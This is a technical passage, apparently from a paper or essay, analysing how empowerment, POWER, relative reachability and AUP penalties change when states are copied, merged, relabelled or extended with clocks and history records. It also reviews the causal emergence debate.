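It remains to average m² over reward functions. The mean of m is 1/2. A single uniform draw has a variance of 1/12 and the average of k draws has a variance of 1/(12k), so m² averages 1/4 + 1/(12k). This gives

POWER(start) = 5/8 + 1/(24k).

At k = 1 the formula gives the familiar 2/3. At k = 2 it gives 31/48, or about 0.646, and it approaches 0.625 as the number of copies grows.

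This happens because averaging shrinks the spread of rewards, and a choice is worth more when the alternatives can differ more. The reward in a single right-hand room might be 0.1 or 0.9, and the agent can avoid the room in the first case and choose it in the second. A lottery over a thousand rooms has an expected reward very close to 0.5 under almost every reward function, so the agent gains less from having the choice.

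The count of reachable end states rises to k + 1, because the agent might end up in any of the rooms. Summing the best probability of reaching each end state is more sensible here. L contributes 1 and each of the k right-hand rooms contributes 1/k, so the sum stays at 2.

| Score at the start | One R | 2 free copies | 8 free copies | 2 random copies | 8 random copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End states within reach | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
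| Sum of best reaching probabilities | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 1.58 | 3.17 | 1 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.646 | 0.630 |
| Share of reward functions that favour right | 1/2 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Splitting a state can never lower empowerment. A coarse sensor reading is a function of the finer one, and processing a signal can't add information to it, so the finer reading carries at least as much information. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) counts this property in empowerment's favour. The paper also requires a power measure to reflect steering rather than luck. It argues that POWER fails this requirement, because a state that gives the agent a lot of reward whatever it does has high POWER even though the agent isn't steering anything.

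POWER correctly falls under random copies if the goals are taken at face value, because the list now includes goals, such as "be in the blue room", that the agent can't secure. The fall could look like another case of luck affecting the score, since the agent's two actions still do exactly what they did before. But the doubtful step was adding those goals when the modeller added the wallpaper.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were drawn at random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards choices that allow more choices later. Random copies don't show the first bias when there are only two doors, because right is still the better door for half of all reward functions. The bias appears when a third door leads to an ordinary room M. With one right-hand room, each door is best a third of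 the time. With random copies, right is best only when the copies' average reward, m, beats both r(L) and r(M). This has probability m² for a given m and 1/4 + 1/(12k) on average, which is 7/24, or 29%, for two colours and approaches 25% as the number of colours grows. If the agent could choose between the two copies, right would be best half the time. Splitting the room therefore makes right more likely to be best when the agent picks the colour, and less likely when the colour is random.

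Many real cases fall between free and random. Suppose there are two right-hand doors, and each leads to its own colour nine times in ten and otherwise to the other colour. The choice between those two doors carries 0.53 bits, like the slippery floor. When two channels never produce the same reading, their capacities C₁ and C₂ combine as log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂). The left door alone carries 0 bits, so the start has an empowerment of log₂(1 + 2^0.53), or about 1.29 bits. Its POWER is about 0.73. Both figures lie between the values for two random copies and two free ones.

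### What the penalties charge

To test the penalties, we again let the agent wait at the start, and we also let it switch between the right-hand rooms once it is inside one of them. The model now has k + 2 states (the start, L and the k copies), and the agent can reach all of them from the start.

Krakovna and colleagues give each state a weight of one divided by the number of states, here 1/(k + 2). With no discounting, an agent that goes left loses access to the start and all k copies, so the penalty is (k + 1)/(k + 2). An agent that goes right loses access to the start and L, so the penalty is 2/(k + 2). At k = 1 both penalties are 2/3. With eight wallpapers, the penalty is 0.9 for going left and 0.2 for going right.

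For the AUP penalty, keep the earlier settings, with one random auxiliary reward and a discount rate close to 1. Waiting keeps k + 2 states available, and the best of them averages (k + 2)/(k + 3). Going left leaves one state, with an average of 1/2. Going right leaves k, and the best of those averages k/(k + 1). Subtracting gives expected penalties of

left: (k + 1)/(2(k + 3)), right: 2/((k + 1)(k + 3)).

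| Right-hand rooms | Relative reachability, left | Relative reachability, right | AUP, left | AUP, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The AUP gap is the larger of the two, at about 20 to 1 with eight rooms. Dividing the penalties by the total value of waiting, as Turner and colleagues do, scales both by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio.

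A gap of this size can change what the agent does. In their objective, the agent receives its task reward minus λ times the rescaled penalty, with λ = 0.67 by default. Suppose the task reward is 1 for going left and 0.8 for going right, and the designers use many auxiliary rewards. With one right-hand room, the penalty is about 0.22 for either door, and the agent goes left. With eight, although the task and the building are the same, going left yields 1 − 0.67 × 0.45 = 0.70 and going right yields 0.8 − 0.67 × 0.02 = 0.79, so the agent goes right.

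The result depends on the agent being able to switch rooms. If each right-hand room locks behind the agent, entering the blue one makes all the others unreachable, and relative reachability gives a penalty of (k + 1)/(k + 2) for either side. The two sides still tie, but both penalties are higher. If chance picks the room and the door then locks, the tie breaks the other way, in favour of going left. With two colours, the agent at the start could reach each colour with probability 1/2. Going left loses the start and a 1/2 chance of each colour, for a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5. Going right and landing in the blue room loses the start, L and the 1/2 chance of green, for a penalty of 2.5/4, or about 0.63. The agent's chance of being in the blue room has risen from 1/2 to 1, but relative reachability ignores gains, so this doesn't offset the loss of green.

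Weighting by number of states is deliberate, because it makes the penalty grow with the number of broken vases. But the formula can't distinguish a hundred vases, which are worth counting separately, from a hundred wallpapers, which are not. Each added detail also multiplies the number of copies. Ten light switches in the right-hand room, each on or off, make 1,024 copies and reduce the penalty for going right to 2/1,026, or about 0.002.

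### Telling the measure which states are copies

Each measure can be repaired. For empowerment, the repair is a sensor that registers "right-hand room" whatever the wallpaper. The agent can then produce two readings, so empowerment at the start state returns to 1 bit for both free and random copies.

POWER returns to 2/3 in both cases if all the right-hand rooms share one randomly drawn reward, because the best reward among the k + 1 end states is then the larger of two draws, and a lottery over the copies gives the same reward as any one of them. The same change to the auxiliary rewards brings both AUP penalties back to 1/4. Sharing rewards this way means giving up Tarsney's assumptions about random goals. A prior that always gives the blue and green rooms the same reward, but can give L a different one, isn't symmetric. It also gives zero probability to every goal that prefers one colour,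 whereas Tarsney requires every region of possible goals to have nonzero probability.

Relative reachability needs one weight per group. Krakovna and colleagues suggest something close to this, giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about reaching some states much more than others. With a weight of 1/k on each right-hand room, the penalties for both doors return to 2/3, provided the agent can switch rooms. If the rooms lock, an agent in the blue room would still be penalized for losing the green one, and with two rooms the penalty for going right would be 2.5/3, or 0.83. Treating the group as a single destination, which the agent has reached when it is in any of the rooms, works in every case. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest computing the penalty over a set of representative states to save effort, but this would have the same weakness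 if the representative were the blue room and the agent had locked itself in the green one.

All of these repairs use a list of which states belong together. Scaling POWER by the size of the model doesn't remove the need for that list. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the model, which is n/(n + 1) for n independent uniform rewards. Suppose we report POWER as a fraction of that ceiling. In the original fork, the ceiling is 3/4, the start scores 0.89 and L scores 0.67. With eight free copies of R, the ceiling is 10/11, the start scores 0.99 and L scores 0.55. The start's score still rises, and L's score now falls, although the modeller didn't change L.

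The list also cannot be derived from the transitions alone, because L and R were already as alike in their transitions as two copies of R are. The modeller has to supply the list, or supply labels from which a general method for finding equivalent states can derive it.

### When a copy is a real option

A defender of the unrepaired measures can reply, as Turner did about Pac-Man, that copies an agent can tell apart and be rewarded for are real options, so the agent's score should rise. For free copies, this reply is correct but incomplete. An agent that prefers blue, for example, is better off with two right-hand doors than with one.

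But the fact that an agent could have a goal doesn't make the goal likely, and independent rewards assume that wallpaper matters as much as the difference between L and R. Suppose instead that only a fraction q of reward functions treat the copies as separate, while the rest give them all the same reward. The POWER of the start is then

(1 − q) × 2/3 + q × (k + 1)/(k + 2).

With q = 0.1 and eight free copies, this is 0.69, compared with 0.90 for fully independent rewards. However many copies there are, it can't exceed 0.70, and the share of reward functions that favour going right can't exceed 55%. Once wallpaper goals are rare, the number of wallpapers hardly matters. The disagreement is then about q, and so about which goals agents actually have.

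Thorstad makes a similar point with a dilemma about Dreamland. If most agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to keep them out of trouble, and the threat that Turner and colleagues describe wouldn't last. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, this solution fails. But then, Thorstad argues, it matters little that shutdown is a single state, because replacing it with a large network of states would hardly change the agent's behaviour.

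The second half of the dilemma is a strong objection to independent rewards but a weaker one to counting in general. Someone could count groups of states that tend to have similar value under any given goal. Shutdown might still be one group, while staying active might allow many. But that argument needs evidence about which differences between states tend to affect their value, and counting states was appealing partly because it seemed to need no such evidence.

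The reply is simpler for empowerment, because the measure involves no goals. If the sensor distinguishes the colours and the agent can choose between them, the extra 0.58 bits reflect real control over what the agent senses. That control may have no value to anyone, as with the prisoner's light switches.

The reply is weakest for penalties, because designers use them to protect things that people care about, not to predict what an agent will do. A cleaning robot that goes left at the fork does lose the ability to choose between eight wallpapers, and the penalty of 0.9 measures that loss accurately. But its owners have no reason to penalize the loss if they don't care which wallpaper the robot can visit.

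## Relabelling and merging what the agent observes

A sensor can ignore the wallpaper by merging readings that differ only in the wallpaper, but a different merge might hide something that matters. Empowerment is a channel capacity, so standard results in information theory determine how renaming or merging observations can change it.

### Why names make no difference

Empowerment at a given state depends only on a table of probabilities. Each row is an action sequence, each column is a final sensor reading, and each cell holds the probability of that reading after that sequence. Renaming the actions or the readings one-to-one only reorders the rows or columns, so it doesn't change empowerment.

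1. Entropy is a sum of terms −p log₂ p, one for each outcome. The sum contains probabilities but no names, and its order doesn't matter.
2. Take any pattern of use for the old actions, and give each renamed action the probability that its old version had. The table now holds the same numbers in different cells, so H(S), H(S | A) and their difference, the mutual information, are the same as before.
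3. Every pattern of use for the old actions has such a counterpart for the new ones, and vice versa. The two tables can therefore produce exactly the same values of mutual information, and the largest value is the same for both.

If someone swaps the signs on the two doors at the fork, empowerment at the start is still 1 bit. Reachability and POWER don't depend on the names of actions either, because both use the best available policy, and renaming actions doesn't change where that policy can lead.

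*Conservative Agency* calls empowerment sensitive to the action encoding. That sensitivity could come from how much a single action accomplishes, since it can't come from the actions' names. Suppose going through a door takes two key presses instead of one, the first to select the door and the second to confirm. One-step empowerment at the start then falls from 1 bit to 0, and the agent needs a horizon of two steps to bring it back to 1 bit.

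The proof also assumes that each action keeps its new name throughout the sequence. Suppose the agent first arrives at random on one of two landings, each with doors to the same two rooms. On each landing, the red button opens the left door and the blue button opens the right one. An agent that fixes its whole action sequence in advance has 1 bit of control over which room it enters. If an electrician swaps the buttons on one landing only, each button leads to either room with equal chance, so this agent's score drops to 0. An agent that can see which landing it is on before choosing a button still has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues cite an example in which this kind of feedback raises the score.

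### Merging can lower empowerment but never raise it

Let A be the agent's action sequence, S the full sensor reading, and M a coarser reading that someone computes from S. The *data-processing inequality* states that

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; S).

To prove it, add up the information that S and M together give about A, in two different orders:

I(A; S) + I(A; M | S) = I(A; M) + I(A; S | M).

The term I(A; M | S) is the information M adds about the action when S is already known. It is zero because M can be computed from S. The loss from merging is therefore I(A; S | M), the information the full reading S adds about the action when the merged reading M is already known. This loss can't be negative because mutual information is never negative.

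The result also holds for empowerment, so merging observations cannot increase it. Under the pattern of actions for which the merged sensor carries the most bits, the full sensor carries at least as many, and it might carry more under another pattern.

Merging is one case of a more general relation between sensors, which David Blackwell described in 1953. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) explains that one channel is less informative than another if someone could reproduce its output by processing the other's output, possibly with added randomness. The less informative channel is never more useful for any decision. But many pairs of sensors have no such relation. If one sensor shows which floor the agent is on and another shows which wing, neither reading determines the other, and either sensor could give the higher empowerment.

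### The ranking can still flip

The inequality compares the same state under two sensors, not two different states. Suppose an agent in a building can go to lobby X or lobby Y. From X it can reach four rooms, two on the first floor and two on the second. From Y it can reach three rooms, each on a different floor. One sensor shows the exact room, and a coarser one shows only the floor.

| State | Sensor shows the room | Sensor shows only the floor |
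|---|---|---|
| X: four rooms on two floors | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Y: three rooms on three floors | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |

Neither score rises when the sensor becomes coarser, as the inequality requires. But an agent that seeks empowerment goes to X with the fine sensor and to Y with the coarse one.

If a merge puts at most k of the old readings in any group, someone who knows the group has at most log₂ k bits of uncertainty about the original reading. The merge therefore can't reduce a state's empowerment by more than log₂ k bits, and a state that leads another by more than that stays ahead. The floor sensor groups the rooms in pairs, so a state can lose up to 1 bit, which is more than X's lead of 0.415 bits.

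### When a merge costs nothing

In a deterministic world, a merge doesn't reduce empowerment at a state if it never joins two readings that the agent can reach from there. If chance plays a part, merging reachable readings leaves empowerment unchanged if and only if they occur in the same proportions under every action that the best pattern of actions uses. Wallpaper colours picked by a coin toss meet this condition.

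Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which merging observations lowers empowerment in one case and leaves it unchanged in another. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle, and its five-step empowerment is computed at every square. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment is highest near the box, because two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not sense it, all squares score the same. The agent can cause just as many changes as before, but it can't observe some of them. If the box is too heavy to move, the scores are the same with and without the box sensor, and squares near the box score lower because the box blocks the way.

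The same merge can lower empowerment at one state or horizon and leave it unchanged at another. An agent six steps from the pushable box can't affect it within five steps, so hiding the box doesn't change the agent's five-step empowerment there.

In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021), the agents can see only a seven-by-seven square of tiles, mostly in front of them. Any two situations that look the same within that square produce the same observation, so a change outside it adds nothing to empowerment until it shows up in a later observation.

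### Choosing a sensor on purpose

Researchers can use this dependence to direct an agent. Salge and colleagues suggest giving an agent only a location sensor if it should concentrate on changing its location. The designer can then make location matter without defining a reward for any particular place.

They also report experiments by Klyubin and colleagues in which a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution, chose where to place an agent's sensors relative to the agent. The agent moved on an endless grid containing a marker substance that was strongest at the centre. Its sensors were numbered, and its reading was the number of the sensor that detected the most substance. When the agent started near the centre, the best sensors clustered around it. When it started farther out, they formed a patch over the centre's approximate position, and farther still they lined up and indicated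 only a direction.

The researchers added a small penalty for each sensor. Some such limit is necessary because, by the data-processing inequality, a search that could keep or merge readings without penalty would never gain by merging them.

Recent work does the same with continuous quantities. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the sensor is a matrix C that selects parts of the future state. The method approximates the effect of the agent's controls as linear and assumes Gaussian noise. For a single agent, empowerment is then

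E ≈ max over Σ of ½ log₂ ( |C F Σ Fᵀ Cᵀ + N| / |N| ).

F records how strongly each control moves each part of the future state, Σ describes how the agent varies its controls, and N describes the sensor noise. The vertical bars stand for determinants. A limit P on the total variance of the controls keeps the result finite.

Suppose P is 6 and the noise in each reading has a variance of 1. A drone in the air can control its heading and its height equally well and independently. If the sensor shows both, the best plan gives each a variance of 3, for a total of 2 × ½ log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If C selects only the heading, the drone puts all its effort there and gets ½ log₂ 7, or 1.40 bits. On the ground, the drone can control only its heading, but a given control effort turns it √2 times as far. It then scores ½ log₂ 13, or 1.85 bits, with either sensor. Selecting the heading therefore reverses the ranking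 of air and ground, as the floor sensor did with the lobbies. (Relabelling is less innocent here, because a matrix that doubles every reading raises the score if the noise stays the same.)

The paper applies the method to a simulated flock of 125 agents, each with a sensor for its own heading. Ordinary flocking rules make all the agents move in one direction, and each agent loses control over its heading. Agents that maximise their own empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which each agent maximised the number of different views it could reach. That flock stayed together and aligned. The models also differ in their dynamics and actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor.

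### Why a coarser model can seem to have more control

Research on *causal emergence* seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2013 to explain how a coarse description of a system could have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. Their measure, *effective information*, is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when an experimenter sets the current state to each possible value equally often.

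A four-state system from Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, shows how this can rise after a merge.

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Three times in four, the next state is equally likely to be any of three states, so the remaining uncertainty is ¾ log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits. Effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If states 1, 2 and 3 are merged into a group G, the system always stays in whichever of G or 4 the experimenter sets. Setting G and 4 equally often then gives an effective information of 1 bit.

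The merge changed the pattern of interventions as well as the description. The experimenter set a state in G three-quarters of the time in the detailed model, but only half the time in the merged model. Applying each pattern to both models separates the effects of the two changes.

| Pattern of interventions | Detailed model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states a quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
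| G half the time (states 1, 2 and 3 equally), 4 half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With either pattern, merging makes no difference. Effective information compares the top left cell with the bottom right one.

Empowerment uses the best pattern, so if an agent could set these states as its actions, it would have 1 bit in both models. This kind of merge can't raise capacity, because setting a group means setting one of its members at random, which an experimenter with full control could already do, and merging the outcomes can't add information. Hoel states that no choice of model can raise effective information above channel capacity. When the channel is symmetric, the uniform pattern is already optimal, so no merge can raise effective information.

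Merging often lowers effective information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2023 survey, describes a network with 1.15 bits of effective information. One merge raises this to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18.

### The debate over the uniform pattern

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain was "a normalization issue". In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, he argued that the pattern for the merged model should follow from the pattern for the detailed one. With that requirement, the comparison stays within a single row of the second table, and the gain disappears.

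Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson's rule would make the causal strength of a light switch depend on its atoms. If "up" covers three times as many atomic arrangements as "down", and the experimenter sets every arrangement equally often, a perfectly reliable switch carries 0.81 bits. Yet anyone testing the switch would try both positions equally often and find 1 bit. Hoel conceded that nobody had proved effective information to be the only correct measure of causation.

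The reply reasonably defends how people test switches. But it doesn't show that the detailed model lacks anything, because an experimenter who can set the atoms can also choose the pattern that yields 1 bit. Measuring power doesn't require settling which fixed pattern is fair, since capacity allows all of them.

A later critique, *Causal Emergence* (2022), objects that interventions on merged variables can be ambiguous. At the fork, for example, "go through a door" has no definite effect until someone says which door. It also finds that the order of merging states and leaving out variables can change the result. It traces these problems to averaging and to the uniform distribution, which is not part of the system under study.

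In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of the uniform pattern and replaces effective information with a score between 0 and 1. The score combines how reliably each state leads to one next state with how rarely different states lead to the same one. It equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. In the example above, the score rises from 0.81/2 = 0.41 to 1/1 = 1.

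Hoel still recommends a uniform pattern but argues that gains no longer depend on it. The example supports this, since under Aaronson's rule the merged model still scores 0.81/1 = 0.81, about twice the detailed model's 0.41. But both models carry 0.81 bits, and the score doubles only because the divisor falls from 2 to 1. The data-processing inequality limits the number of bits but not their share of the maximum. This share may help in judging how tidy a description is, but it can't measure how much an agent controls. A reliable two-position switch and a reliable dial with 256 settings both score 1, although the switch carries 1 bit and the dial carries 8.

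Much of the newer work uses a uniform distribution at each level. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the revised score to every possible way of grouping the states. A system with eight states has 4,140 such groupings. In a six-state example that scores 0.63 in full detail, one grouping lowers the score to 0.13 and another of the same size raises it to 0.84. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) also applies the uniform distribution directly to the merged variable, then spreads each intervention evenly over the detailed states inside the group.

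Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, argues that causal power peaks at an intermediate scale in systems with local interactions. In a simulated magnet of 64 × 64 sites, effective information per block rises from 0.03 bits for single sites to 1.46 for blocks 16 sites wide, then falls to 1.08 for blocks 32 sites wide. The location of this peak depends on counting per block. Multiplying by the number of blocks gives about 202 bits at width 2 (1,024 blocks) and 23 bits at width 16 (16 blocks), which moves the peak to the smaller blocks.

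Another approach is to check whether a coarse description keeps everything that helps predict its own future. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) calls a merged variable emergent if the detailed past predicts the variable's future no better than the merged past does. The grouping into G and 4 passes this test, because knowing which state within G the system is in doesn't help predict whether it will stay in G. Under this definition, the merged model never counts as having more information than the detailed one. Hoel objects that such tests identify valid summaries without measuring what they contribute causally. The test doesn't measure an agent's power either. A sensor stuck on one reading passes because its future is perfectly predictable, but an agent with that sensor has an empowerment of 0.

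Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, say that emergence occurs when a permitted coarse-graining improves a chosen attribute, and they exclude pure renaming. In one example, merging 450 network nodes into nine communities improves three measures of cohesion, but in another network the same reduction worsens all three. Under their definition, the four-state system shows emergence if the chosen attribute is effective information, but not if it is capacity. The definition describes the disagreement accurately but leaves open which attribute to choose.

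### The scrambled control panel

Empowerment does not depend on how states are named, which can also look like a defect. Suppose a panel has four buttons, and each takes the user to the room named on its label. If someone shuffles the wiring at random, the user can still reach all four rooms, so empowerment stays at 2 bits, but most people would much rather have the original panel.

One reply is that the rewiring takes no ability away from a user who knows about it. There are 24 possible wirings, but a user who can return to the panel needs only three presses to find the right one, since the fourth button must lead to the remaining room. A trained agent has usually had far more practice than that. The labels don't matter to such an agent, so a measure that gave them weight would show a loss that doesn't exist.

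Empowerment can account for a user who doesn't know the wiring, but only if the modeller includes the wiring in the state of the world. Salge and colleagues distinguish the average empowerment of an agent that knows the state from the empowerment of one that doesn't. The second agent has to average the transition probabilities over the states it can't tell apart. If all 24 wirings are equally likely, each button leads to each room with probability 1/4, and the user's empowerment is 0. A user who knows only that the top two buttons lead to the ground floor and the bottom two lead upstairs has 1 bit of empowerment. This is consistent with Salge and colleagues' general result that knowing more about the state never lowers average empowerment.

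This only partly answers the objection. The calculation describes what a user can do with a given amount of knowledge, but leaves out the time needed to learn more. If every room had its own panel with its own wiring, a user who had mastered one panel would have to learn the next one from scratch. Someone who already knew all the wirings would have 2 bits at each panel, the same as if every panel were correctly labelled.

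The calculation also assumes that users act on what they know, but some people will press the labelled button anyway. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power handles this case because it uses a model of what a person would do for each goal. Suppose the goals are to reach each of four rooms, and an electrician has swapped two of the buttons. A person who trusts the labels reaches two rooms reliably and never reaches the other two when they want to, so the score falls from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Empowerment computed from the panel's true wiring stays at 2 bits. The lower figure is more useful for a person facing an unfamiliar panel in a fire.

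## Adding clocks and records of the past to the state

A user working out the wiring of an unfamiliar panel has to remember which buttons they have tried. A model of that user must put this memory into the state, since an MDP has no other place for it. Modellers usually add either a *clock*, which shows how much time has passed, or a *full record* of everything the agent has done or observed so far. Either addition splits each state into many copies, one for each time or each possible past, and the agent can never return to a copy it has left.

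A lamp that is either off or on illustrates the effects. At every step, the agent either presses the switch or waits. With no clock or record, the agent can reach both states from either one. Its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon, and its POWER is 2/3 under independent uniform rewards, because it can keep the lamp in whichever state has the higher reward. The start of the fork has the same two scores, even though the agent can choose only once there and can choose at every step with the lamp.

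### Why modellers add a clock

In some tasks, the state must include the time. Suppose the agent earns a reward if the lamp is on when a bell rings at step 10, and pays for the electricity it uses until then. Whether it should press the switch depends on how soon the bell will ring, so "off" is not a complete state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends adding the remaining time to the state in tasks like this, or the elapsed time if the limit never varies. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves that when an environment's rules change on a schedule, adding the scheduler's position to the state makes the model Markov again.

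*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to include time. The common method replaces each state s with the pair (t, s). The other keeps the original states and gives the value function a separate time index. Both give the same values for any given policy and reward, V((t, s)) = Vₜ(s), so the choice makes no difference to an agent with a fixed task. It does matter for a power measure, because only the first method adds states for the measure to count or assign random rewards to.

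### Penalties when no state ever returns

Suppose the clock runs from 0 to 10 and the agent has a third action, which permanently breaks the lamp. The lamp is off at time 0, so there are 31 states: one at time 0, and three (off, on and broken) at each of the ten later times.

Unreachability, 1 − reach(s, b), is the simpler penalty that relative reachability improves on. Without a clock or discounting, pressing the switch incurs no penalty, because the agent can undo it by pressing again. If the state includes a clock and the baseline b is the starting state, the penalty is 1 whatever the agent does, even if it only waits, because it can never return to time 0.

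This happened in one of Krakovna and colleagues' own tests, a gridworld with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt. The belt works as a clock because it moves after every action and the agent can never restore the starting arrangement. The unreachability penalty, measured from the starting state, didn't lead the agent to take the dish off the belt, as relative reachability did, but only because the penalty was stuck at 1. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the measure "is just constant" there, and called this an artifact of the gridworld. A summary of the experiments, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, compares the constant penalty to a movement penalty. A movement penalty gives the agent a reason to finish sooner, but no reason to prefer one route over another of the same length.

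A fairer baseline is the state the lamp would be in at the same moment if the agent had never acted. The table compares both baselines, without discounting.

| Penalty | Waited once | Pressed once | Pressed twice | Smashed the lamp at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, no clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachability, clock, starting state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreachability, clock, same time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
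| Relative reachability, no clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Relative reachability, clock, starting state | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Relative reachability, clock, same time | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.61 |

With the same-time baseline, both penalties return to 0 once the agent has switched the lamp off again. But while the lamp is on at time 1, the agent can no longer reach "off at time 1", so the unreachability penalty is as high for pressing the switch as for smashing the lamp. Relative reachability gives pressing the switch a lower penalty because it compares all the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached by waiting. Pressing the switch loses only one of 31 states, since every later state is still reachable, while smashing the lamp loses 19.

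Relative reachability measured from the starting state also distinguishes them at first, but the penalty for letting time pass soon far exceeds the difference. By time 10, an agent that has only waited has a penalty of 30/31. The same-time baseline has a different weakness near the end of the clock. Smashing the lamp at step 10 adds a penalty of only 1/31, the same as pressing the switch, because no later states are left to lose. If the clock stops only because the experiment ends, an agent could wait until the last step to break things.

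Methods that learn from experience which acts are irreversible can have the same problem. *Learning to Undo* (2025) scores each step from one state to the next by taking all pairs of visits to the two states within a run and computing the share in which the second state comes later. A score near 1 marks the step as irreversible, and a score near 0.5 marks it as reversible. An agent that presses the switch at random sees off and on in either order about equally often, so those steps score about 0.5. If the state includes a clock, the second state always comes later, so every step scores 1.

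In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to give each state a number that tends to rise over time. In a 7 × 7 grid with vases, the number stayed level while the agent walked about, and it jumped by roughly the same amount whenever a vase broke. When they added a clock to the state, the network relied on it and the number rose by a constant at every step, but most of the jumps remained visible. They propose a penalty proportional to the rise, so breaking a vase would still be penalised more than walking. They also suggest passing the rise through a step function. If the step is at zero, every rise gets the same penalty, so with the clock, walking would be penalised as much as breaking a vase.

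The problem also affects exploration methods. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) reports on NovelD, which rewards an agent for observations it hasn't yet met in the current run. In MiniHack, a set of game environments, the observations include a time counter, so every observation was new and NovelD failed completely. The paper suggests extracting the relevant features before counting, but somebody then has to decide which features are relevant. Krakovna made a similar point on AXRP when she said that a useful side-effect penalty has to draw on human preferences, which can enter through the representation. Leaving time out of the comparison reflects a mild preference of this kind, since nobody wants to penalize an agent for the passage of time.

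A clock that repeats does less harm. When the schedules in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* are periodic, the state needs only the phase and the time within it. If the clock shows only the day of the week, the state "off on Monday" can recur, so undiscounted reachability again treats pressing the switch as harmless.

### A choice made once and a choice made at every step

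Adding a clock to the state doesn't change empowerment. After n steps the clock reads n whatever the agent did, so it adds no information about the actions. Empowerment is still 1 bit for the lamp and at the start of the fork.

POWER changes if every combination of state and time gets its own random reward. L might be worth 0.9 at step 1 and 0.2 at step 2. An agent that enters L or R commits itself to a long run of independent draws that average about 1/2, so it gains little from choosing between them. The POWER of the start is about 0.54 at γ = 0.9 and 0.51 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. An agent already locked in L has a POWER of 1/2, only slightly less than one that can still choose a room.

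The agent with the lamp can take the better of two fresh draws at every step, so its POWER stays at 2/3 for any γ. Adding the clock therefore distinguishes the lamp from the fork, which had the same POWER without it. The difference is real, since an option the agent can use again is worth more for many purposes than one it can use once. But a permanent choice can matter a great deal, and here it adds almost nothing to POWER, because nearly every reward function drawn this way favors L at some moments and R at others.

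Repeating clocks fall in between. With γ close to 1, the POWER of the fork's start is the expected value of the larger of two averages, each taken over one cycle. This value is 2/3 without a clock, 37/60 (about 0.62) if the clock alternates between day and night, 0.56 if it shows the day of the week and 0.53 if it shows the hour.

The AUP penalty is affected in the same way. At the fork with a do-nothing action, the expected penalty for going through either door was 1/4 per step. With a non-repeating clock, independent auxiliary rewards for each state and time, and γ close to 1, it falls to about 0, because the long-run average reward is close to 1/2 whether the agent goes through a door or stays. Smashing the lamp still has a penalty, because it removes a choice the agent could have made again at every step, but the penalty drops from 1/4 to 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Adding a clock to this kind of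 random auxiliary reward would therefore leave the agent with almost no penalty for going through one-way doors.

### Keeping a full record

A clock distinguishes pasts only by their length, whereas a full record also distinguishes pasts of the same length. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) starts from complete histories of observations, rewards and actions, because this requires no assumptions about the environment. But "no history ever repeats", so an agent can't learn by counting how often it has been in a state. Hutter therefore uses a function that maps histories to a smaller set of states.

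A record may contain the agent's observations, its actions, or both. For a working lamp, observations and actions give the same information, because anyone who knows the starting state can work out the presses from the sequence of off and on, and vice versa. At the fork they differ, because once the agent is in L, a record of observations only repeats L, while a record of actions still shows which buttons the agent presses, even though the presses have no effect.

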